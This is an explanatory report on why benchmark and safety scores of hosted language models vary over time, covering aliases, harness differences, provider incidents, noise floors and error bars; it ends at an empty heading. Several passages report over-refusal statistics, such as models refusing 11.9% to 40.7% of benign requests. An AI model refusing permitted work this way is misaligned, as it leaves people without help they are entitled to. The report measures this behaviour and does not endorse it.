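# Measuring how the capability and safety scores of hosted language models vary over time

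## What is a benchmark reading of a hosted model, and what does volatility mean?

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Many of the strongest models are instead hosted, which means the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and controls the settings, while users send requests over the internet and receive answers.

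Someone who downloads a model can keep the file and run the same version next year, but the user of a hosted model has only a name and whatever the provider discloses about the system behind it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe such a system as a hidden procedure between input text and output text, which may contain several models along with filters and other processing. They warn of a "versioning problem", in which two runs under one label may reach different systems. A score from March therefore describes the system that ran in March, and people have to test again to find out whether it still holds in September.

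### Endpoints, aliases and pinned snapshots

An endpoint is the address and model name to which a user sends requests at a particular provider. The definition includes the provider because several companies often serve the same model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is called `claude-sonnet-4-6` on Anthropic's own service and `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6` on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon rents out models from many developers. These are two endpoints, and a test covers only the one it was run on.

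Some model names are aliases, which the provider may point to a new version without changing the name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists one called `chat-latest`, which points to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved it to a new version on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. A program that sent requests to `chat-latest` all summer would have reached at least three different models.

A pinned snapshot is a name that the provider says will always serve the same version. It can look much like an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias on Anthropic's service for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic dropped the dates in the next generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned snapshot.

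The pin covers less than users may assume. Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour (see the next section). Anthropic also retires pinned names on a schedule. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that combined a choice of exact version with lasting access and assurances that outsiders could rely on. Anthropic's pinned names partly provide the first, but outsiders still have to trust that the pin holds.

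### From question to score

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used one, has 198 hard science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has described how such a test works. A program puts each question into a prompt template, which might, for instance, tell the model to reason step by step and finish with a single letter. It sends this prompt to the endpoint with settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Another piece of code then finds the letter in the response and compares it with the key. The score is the share of the 198 questions answered correctly. Evaluators usually run the whole set 8 to 32 times and average the scores.

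The harness is the software, prompts, settings and grading rules that turn answers into a score. Harnesses differ even for a test this simple. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that each had its own prompt template, with a default temperature of 0, 0.5 or 1. Evaluators also cannot always use the same setting for every model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature.

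A capability score such as this one measures the share of tasks the model solves, and higher is better. Safety scores are less uniform. Some measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, models of the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but complied with only 78 to 84% of harmless prompts that looked risky.

The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests is therefore a separate safety score, on which lower is better. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports rates from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 models. A third kind of score counts unsafe acts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a violation rate for each of 72 models controlling a robotic care assistant. It also reports how often each model refused benign instructions, which averaged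 11.9%.

The evidence is against using one of these numbers in place of the others. *SSP-Bench* found a strong correlation (0.836) between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, but the other two studies found practically none between harmful behaviour and over-refusal (−0.032 and −0.099). All three compared different models with each other, so they don't show whether the two kinds of refusal rise and fall together within a single endpoint over time. Anyone reporting that a model's "safety score" moved therefore needs to say which score.

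### What a reading has to record

A reading is one score from one evaluator, on one benchmark, for one endpoint, on a stated date. If any of these is missing, the score is hard to compare with a later one.

The date matters because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the model names and recommended that users who rely on image inputs rerun their evaluations. An image-test score for GPT-6 Sol dated only "September 2026" could come from before or after the fix.

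A reading depends on the evaluator because each one uses its own harness. It also depends on the endpoint, since the model's name alone doesn't establish what ran. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that "Claude" covers several families, versions, reasoning modes and access routes, but most reporting forms ask only for the model name. Epoch AI encountered a related problem with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. When requests went to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, the setting for how long the model should reason was lost, so all three reasoning levels performed the same.

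*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also recommends version numbers for the evaluation itself. These records are especially important when a test is repeated over time, because an unrecorded change to the test code can look exactly like a change in the model.

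### Who counts as a third party

Longpre and colleagues rank evaluations by independence. First-party evaluations are done by the developer, second-party evaluations by a contractor, and third-party evaluations by independent outsiders. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. Independent evaluators must use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and publish without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have an institution that can sustain the work over time. Someone tracking an endpoint for a year needs those last two conditions more than most evaluators do.

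Many real arrangements are borderline cases. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disputes over publication soon followed, and argues that independent evaluation still depends on the companies' goodwill. In the provider comparison described above, OpenRouter donated the credits for experiments on its platform, while Epoch AI kept editorial control. Under Adan and colleagues' definition, the donation does not necessarily disqualify the result, but readers should know about it.

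### The parts of a reading

The same simple model serves for every comparison of readings:

reading = true score on that date + evaluator offset + chance error

The true score is the average the endpoint would get over unlimited runs of the test on that date. The evaluator offset is the consistent difference between one evaluator's scores and another's for the same model on the same date. Chance error is the difference between runs when neither the model nor the test has changed, and the variation it produces is the noise floor.

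Measurement scientists have long used this scheme for comparing laboratories. The basic model in the ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* consists of a general mean, a laboratory's bias and an error term. *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Reference Value and Degrees of Equivalence* writes it as x = Y + b + e, where Y is the value common to all laboratories, b is one laboratory's bias and e is the error within that laboratory. The US standards institute NIST has also split the variation in language-model benchmark results into parts, using a more elaborate statistical model for 22 hosted models and three benchmarks.

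The borrowed term "true" is too strong, because most benchmarks have no accepted reference harness to define a correct value. Only the differences between evaluators' offsets are observable, so any convenient zero point will do.

The word "steady" also needs caution. *Learning from microarray interlaboratory studies* (Duewer, Jones and colleagues, 2009) analysed three rounds of gene-expression measurements over seven months, in which laboratories received nominally identical samples each time. One participant's repeat measurements agreed closely within a round but much less well between rounds. Duewer and colleagues attributed this to probable undocumented changes in that participant's procedure, which they could do because the samples had stayed the same. A hosted model may itself change between measurements, so a change in its scores could come from the model or from the measurement procedure.

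Drift is a real change over time in how the served system behaves. It appears in a reading only if it changes the true score on the benchmark used. For example, GPQA-Diamond is text-only, so it cannot directly reveal a fault in image encoding. Drift that later reverses, such as a fault that a provider introduces and then fixes, is a temporary change.

### One six-point fall, three explanations

Suppose one evaluator publishes a score of 78% for an endpoint in March, and a different evaluator publishes 72% for the same endpoint and benchmark in June. On a benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond, the gap is about 12 questions. The table gives four sets of invented values, in percentage points, that would each produce these two readings.

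| Explanation | True score, March → June | Offset, first → second evaluator | Chance error, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 78 → 72 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Offset only | 75 → 75 | +3 → −3 | 0 → 0 |
| Chance only | 75 → 75 | 0 → 0 | +3 → −3 |
| Some of each | 76 → 74 | +1 → −1 | +1 → −1 |

The two published numbers give no reason to prefer one row over another. Chance could plausibly produce a six-point difference. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and runs with an unchanged setup varied in the same range. Using more questions and more repeats reduces this error.

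If the March evaluator had also run the June test with the same harness, the offset would cancel in the subtraction, leaving only drift and chance. Under ISO's rule, a difference that random error could explain has not been established as real. Matching readings don't prove that the endpoint stayed the same, either. Two readings can both be 75% despite a real fall of six points if the second evaluator's harness yields scores six points higher.

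### Observed and true volatility

Volatility is how much a score changes over time. Observed volatility is how much the published readings change, including changes due to chance error, and true volatility is how much the true score changes.

Take an evaluator who runs a panel, meaning a fixed set of test questions that comes back on every date, once a month with the same harness. The scores are 76, 79, 74, 77 and 74. Their standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, is 2.1 points, and that is the observed volatility. To get at the true volatility one needs the noise floor. If chance errors are independent of the real movements, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

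observed variance = true variance + noise variance

The observed variance here is 4.5. If the noise floor is 2 points, the noise variance is 4, which leaves 0.5 for real movement, or a true volatility of about 0.7 points. If the noise floor is 1.5 points, the same five scores imply a true volatility of 1.5 points. If it is 2.5 points, noise alone could account for all the observed variance. An estimate from five readings is very rough, but the example shows why readers can't tell how much a model is changing from a chart of monthly scores alone. If the scores come from several evaluators, differences between their offsets increase the observed variance further.

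### Change within an endpoint and change between versions

Volatility here refers to changes in one endpoint's scores over time. Differences between named versions are a separate matter, though headlines tend to describe both as a model getting better or worse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A buyer can use a gap between their scores to choose between them, but the gap isn't evidence that either endpoint has drifted, since an evaluator could measure it in a single afternoon. In the robotic-care study, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of benign instructions, a higher rate than other Claude models. This is also a difference between versions rather than evidence of drift.

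An alias such as OpenAI's `chat-latest` can drift even if the snapshots behind it stay constant, because its users get a different model when OpenAI points the name to a new one. Michaelov and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2023, in which performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users of an alias that moved from one version to the other would have seen a sudden change. The comparison gives no reason to think that anything changed for users who had pinned the March version.

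## What can change behind a model name that stays the same?

A pinned snapshot fixes the weights, but an answer depends on much more. Suppose a programmer types a question into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The product adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. It also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, and selects how much of the earlier conversation to include. It sends all this to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs reach the model. A router sends the request to a server, whose chips calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), rounding the numbers to some level of precision, and sampling code then picks a token.

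The provider can change any of these layers without changing the model's name.

| Layer | What an outside tester would see if it changed |
|---|---|
| Weights behind an alias | A lasting step in scores, often up on some tests and down on others |
| System prompt | A step in tests run through the product, but nothing in API tests where the tester writes the prompt |
| Default reasoning effort | Faster answers and lower scores on hard tasks (or the reverse), but only for testers who leave the setting alone |
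| Context handling | Losses on long tasks, with little or no effect on single questions |
| Request routing | A few bad answers among normal ones, in a proportion that can vary by the hour |
| Hardware | Small differences that depend on which machine answered |
| Numerical precision | Different word choices, sometimes even at temperature 0, usually with little effect on scores |
| Sampling code | Stray foreign characters, broken code or sudden switches of language |

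People who test through the API usually supply their own system prompt and conversation history, and can often set the effort level too, so changes a provider makes to these inside a product don't affect their tests. Changes to routing, hardware, precision or sampling can affect both API and product users.

### New weights under an old name

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and it updated the model again in June. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the May update as improving style and quality, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers. Safety scores also changed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). On difficult prompts involving gore, the share of answers that stayed within policy rose from 0.604 to 0.797 with the May update and to 0.827 with the June one. On prompts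 involving hate, it stayed at 1.000 in May, then fell to 0.965 in June. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that surround the model in production, so the filters can't explain the differences, and new weights are the most likely cause.

According to the same system card, its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. Someone who compares a model's launch score with its score in a later card may therefore be comparing two versions of the model that share a name.

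GPT-5.6 Sol is a more confusing case because two versions were in use at once. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that on August 6 the company put a new version, tuned for everyday conversation, in the Chat part of ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the existing version in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for coding. A reading labelled "GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026" could come from either version unless it also names the product.

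Little public evidence shows how much the two versions differ. OpenAI gives scores for both on a few biology tests. On one of them, which asks the model to design DNA sequences, the July version succeeded on 13.7% of attempts and the August version on 12.55%. The test has 550 tasks, so the gap is about six tasks, and chance could easily produce it. Most of the other comparisons are between the August version and GPT-5.5 Instant, including the headline result that responses containing a factual error were 68% less common. Those comparisons don't show what changed for someone who had been using the July version in Chat.

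### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which changed the model's weights.

First, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because the models sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

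The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of that record, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

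The company took more than a week to find the cause. The bug had passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and it appeared only in stale sessions. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. On April 16, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

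The trade publication InfoQ calls this "a 3% quality drop" in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. That description is too broad because the 3% comes from one evaluation out of a larger set. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the figure means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score.

The complaints were hard to reconcile because the three changes started and ended on different dates. From March 4 to 26, only the effort change was active. It then overlapped with the reasoning bug until April 7, the bug continued alone until April 10, and none of the three was active for the next six days. Opus 4.7 had the length limit from its first day in Claude Code, so anyone who tested it there during launch week measured the impaired setup and had no earlier results for that model to compare with.

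Anthropic says that the API was unaffected throughout. Two evaluators could therefore run the same coding tasks on March 1 and March 15 and both be right despite getting different results. One uses Claude Code with its default settings and finds that scores fell. The other uses the API, sets the effort to high both times, and finds no change, because only the first evaluator's setup changed.

When a test is run through Claude Code, the product is part of the harness, so its version number should be reported with the score. Version 2.1.101 fixed the reasoning bug, and all three problems were gone by version 2.1.116. The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so an evaluator whose harness was built on it could have had them without using Claude Code.

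Outsiders found signs of the trouble without a benchmark. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Those symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified. But the tasks in ordinary sessions differ from week to week, so some of the shift could come from the tasks rather than the product.

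### How much context handling can matter

Anthropic did not say how much the reasoning bug lowered any benchmark score, but an experiment with another model suggests that such losses can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and the system used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning.

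The result shows that the same model can score 25 points higher or lower depending on what the software around it retains. It can't be used to estimate the effect in Claude Code, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number and memory matters far more in these games than it would in a set of science questions.

That July, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, in its Codex product. OpenAI "corrected" the windows of the GPT-5.6 models from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, according to the release notes for Codex version 0.144.6, which were merged on July 18 and quoted in nocode.tech's *OpenAI Quietly Shrank Codex's Context Window by 27%*. Codex makes 95% of the window usable, so users went from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. The limit came from Codex rather than the model, whose published window is 1.05 million tokens according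 to *The 272K Reality* (2026), a blog post about the change.

A short task in Codex would fit in either context window. A long one would now reach the limit sooner and go through compaction more often, and the Codex team had found in 2025 that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A loss on long tasks is therefore plausible, but a comparison of Codex before and after this release could not show that the window caused it, because the release also updated the instructions that Codex gives to the model.

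### Three faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

The spring 2026 problems were in products, but the faults Anthropic had in August and September 2025 were in its servers and affected the API. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes them in unusual detail. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and serves it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

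The first fault was a routing error. Starting on August 5, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens, which Anthropic had not yet released. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent more requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on its own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16. The rollout on Bedrock was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

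The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its API. The system then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English questions could contain Thai characters, or code with obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until August 28 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The third began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor is built for 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates the model's code for the chip, converted only some operations to 32-bit. Different parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

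In late August 2025 it deployed new sampling code that it believed had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been masking another bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the behaviour.

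Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on September 4. It rolled back Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports that fitted the bug. Staff could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that back too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which can slightly change which tokens are eligible, so the repaired system was not quite the same as the one before the fault.

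Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token does not always lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits it relied on them too heavily. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates, which made the reports look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. And when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

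Pinning would not have helped an outside tester here, because the weights never changed. Testing through Bedrock or Vertex AI would have helped a great deal, because the output corruption and the compiler fault did not affect either platform and the routing error was much rarer there. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

### Smaller faults, and changes with no visible effect

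A month later, after complaints about Codex, OpenAI looked for similar problems. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. It also describes a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that forces output into a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

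The team also found that two extra line breaks, which OpenAI's software had started adding around the description of the model's tools, had no effect on performance. Two months of prompt changes had not contributed to a regression either. Detecting a change behind an endpoint is therefore not enough to show that its scores have changed.

Providers make many such changes on purpose. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes constant adjustments to the rules that route requests. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level code that performs the model's calculations. Together with related improvements, this cut serving costs by 20%. The company also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. OpenAI says it aims to preserve the model's intelligence, and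 it has invested in tools to check that the new code is correct. But it reports only cost and efficiency figures for these changes, with no quality scores from before and after.

### The dilution effect

The routing error of 2025 gave nearly a third of Claude Code users at least one bad server, yet a benchmark average might hardly have moved. Simple arithmetic explains how both can be true. Let *s* be the average score on normal requests, *p* the share of requests that a fault affects, and *L* the average loss on each affected request. The overall average is then

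(1 − p) × s + p × (s − L) = s − p × L

and so

fall in average score = share of requests affected × loss per affected request

Anthropic did not publish the loss per misrouted request, so the table assumes 20 points. Its last column gives the largest possible fall, which would happen only if every affected answer went from right to wrong.

| Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Share | Fall at a 20-point loss | Largest possible fall |
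|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.036 points | 0.18 points |
| Initial rate from August 5 | 0.8% | 0.16 points | 0.8 points |
| Worst hour of August 31 | 16% | 3.2 points | 16 points |

On a test with 198 questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, a fall of 0.16 points is about a third of one question. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a full run would contain 1.6 such questions on average, and one run in five would contain none. In a run during the worst hour, about 32 questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and the model would have given about six fewer correct answers. Only an evaluator running the test around that time would have seen the drop.

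Treating each request as independently routed is a simplification, because the routing was sticky. If a tester's requests tended to stay on the server they reached first, most runs would have looked normal and a few would have scored very badly. The expected fall in the score would be the same, but any single run would be a much less reliable measure of it.

Long tasks need a different calculation. A coding agent may send 50 requests during one task. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a third of such tasks would include at least one misrouted request. In the same way, a small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users. The formula still works if *p* is the share of tasks affected and *L* is the loss per affected task. But *L* may be small, since the model may be able to detect and correct an error.

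Here *p* is the share of the test's own requests that are affected, which can be very different from the share among users. The reasoning bug of 2026 occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. Automated benchmarks rarely pause that long, so for most of them *p* would have been close to zero, however many users had the problem. The length limit, by contrast, applied to everyone using the affected models in Claude Code. When *p* equals 1, even a modest loss shows up in full in the test score.

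### Do providers degrade models on purpose?

Many users suspect that providers quietly weaken their models to save computing power. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Tibo reported that OpenAI's investigation found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline in Codex. The team attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used the product, such as more sessions long enough to need compaction.

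The denials are fairly credible. Both companies named specific faults and disclosed embarrassing details about how they had missed them. Some evidence also suggests that saving money was not the motive. Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency when it moved to the exact sampling method, and the reasoning bug forced its servers to reprocess text that would otherwise have been stored.

Anthropic made the effort change of March 2026 deliberately, knowing that quality would fall slightly, and explained it to users in a message inside the product. The company's denial is therefore accurate only if "our models" excludes the default settings through which most people use them. InfoQ quotes one commenter who suspected that cost was the real reason for clearing old reasoning and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Another objected to changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results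 obtained with an older one. The second complaint is easier to act on, since a provider could meet it by announcing each change.

Outsiders can test whether a provider serves a weaker model at busy times by running a panel repeatedly at busy and quiet hours. If it does, scores should be lower when demand is high. Even a clear pattern would not show that the provider intended it, though. In August 2025 the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests varied by the hour, which Anthropic attributed to a mistake.

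## How much do scores vary when nothing has changed?

Two runs of the same test can produce different scores, for example at busy and quiet hours, even if the provider changes nothing. Part of this variation comes from randomness that providers deliberately use when the model picks its words. The rest comes from computation that differs slightly between identical requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, call these intentional and unintentional non-determinism. Together they set the noise floor, and evaluators need to know its size before they interpret a change in score.

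### Why identical requests get different answers

The sampling code normally draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Low temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and at zero the code always takes the most probable one. Answers from hosted models usually still vary at temperature zero, even though this rule should produce the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a post from an AI company, explains why. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions, and a tiny discrepancy can swap the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable.

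Thinking Machines found that the variation comes mainly from how a server's software splits up additions, which changes with the number of requests in the batch. That number depends on traffic, which no individual user can see or control. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their work.

To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of the Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This fix made the server slower. In a separate speed test, a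 job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even with an improved version of the fix.

Outsiders can't install this fix on a provider's servers, and they may reach different hardware from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the probabilities it returned for the next token kept fluctuating around their averages. The Feynman experiment shows that answers can differ at busy hours, but none of this evidence shows that they are worse.

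### From one token to a failed task

Changing a word often doesn't change the score, since two chains of reasoning can reach the same multiple-choice answer. It matters more for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for checking solutions. Two runs of one model at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

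The same study measured the combined effect of such accidents. It tested three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. One of the models, Devstral-2, ran on the servers of its developer, Mistral. With one of the agent programs and its usual temperature, it averaged 63.5% and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%.

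Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of scores for any combination of model and agent program, and sometimes increased it. It also changed what the test measured. One model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Other agent tests show similar instability. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, measured it by accident. Two of its setups differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have had the same results. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. With a second model, 12.7% flipped. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications and the least on simple ones. It attributes this to longer tasks having more decision points at which two runs can diverge.

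### The standard error of a pass rate

The usual way to put an error bar on a score is to calculate its standard error, the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. If a model passes a randomly chosen question with probability *p*, the variance of one result is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, so

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

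If a model scores 58% on a panel of 50 coding tasks, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, in each direction, so it runs from 44% to 72%. Cutting the margin to 3 points would require about 1,040 tasks.

Even 14 points may be too low, because the factor of 1.96 assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that error bars based on this assumption are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

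### The same panel again, or new questions

The 28-point interval includes variation that doesn't affect a repeated panel. The formula treats the 50 tasks as a random draw from a larger supply, so it allows for another draw being easier or harder. Trackers such as LiveNerf and MarginLab reuse the same panel of tasks, so their scores don't vary for this reason. If they did, an interval of 28 points would make small panels useless for tracking a model.

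A model might always pass 70 of a panel's 100 questions, always fail 20, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 10. Its score would average 75%. Only those 10 questions can change the score, and each has a variance of 0.25, so the number of correct answers has a variance of 2.5. The score's standard deviation between runs is therefore √2.5, or about 1.6 percentage points, whereas the simple formula gives √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points.

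Both numbers are correct, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how they are related. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model passes question *i*. The total variance is the sum of two parts.

| Source of variation | Variance per question | In the example | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same question | average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) | 0.0250 | 1.6 points |
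| Different questions | average of (*pᵢ* − *p*)² | 0.1625 | 4.0 points |
| Total | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.1875 | 4.3 points |

The first row is the noise floor of a repeated panel, meaning how much the score would vary if the same model took this panel again. The last row shows how much it would vary across sets of 100 new questions of the same kind. NIST's guidance makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider supply of such questions, and warns that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

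Two tests with the same average score can have different noise floors. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, so scores on a repeated panel of table problems would vary less. The simple formula would miss this difference, because it would give both tests the same error for the same number of questions.

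Real panels also mix stable and unstable questions, though less tidily than the example. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. The model was self-hosted and had been deliberately chosen as likely to be erratic. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 every time. Because of this mixture, the noise floor can be lower than the simple formula predicts. For Devstral-2's score of 63.5% on 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1.

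### Measuring the noise floor

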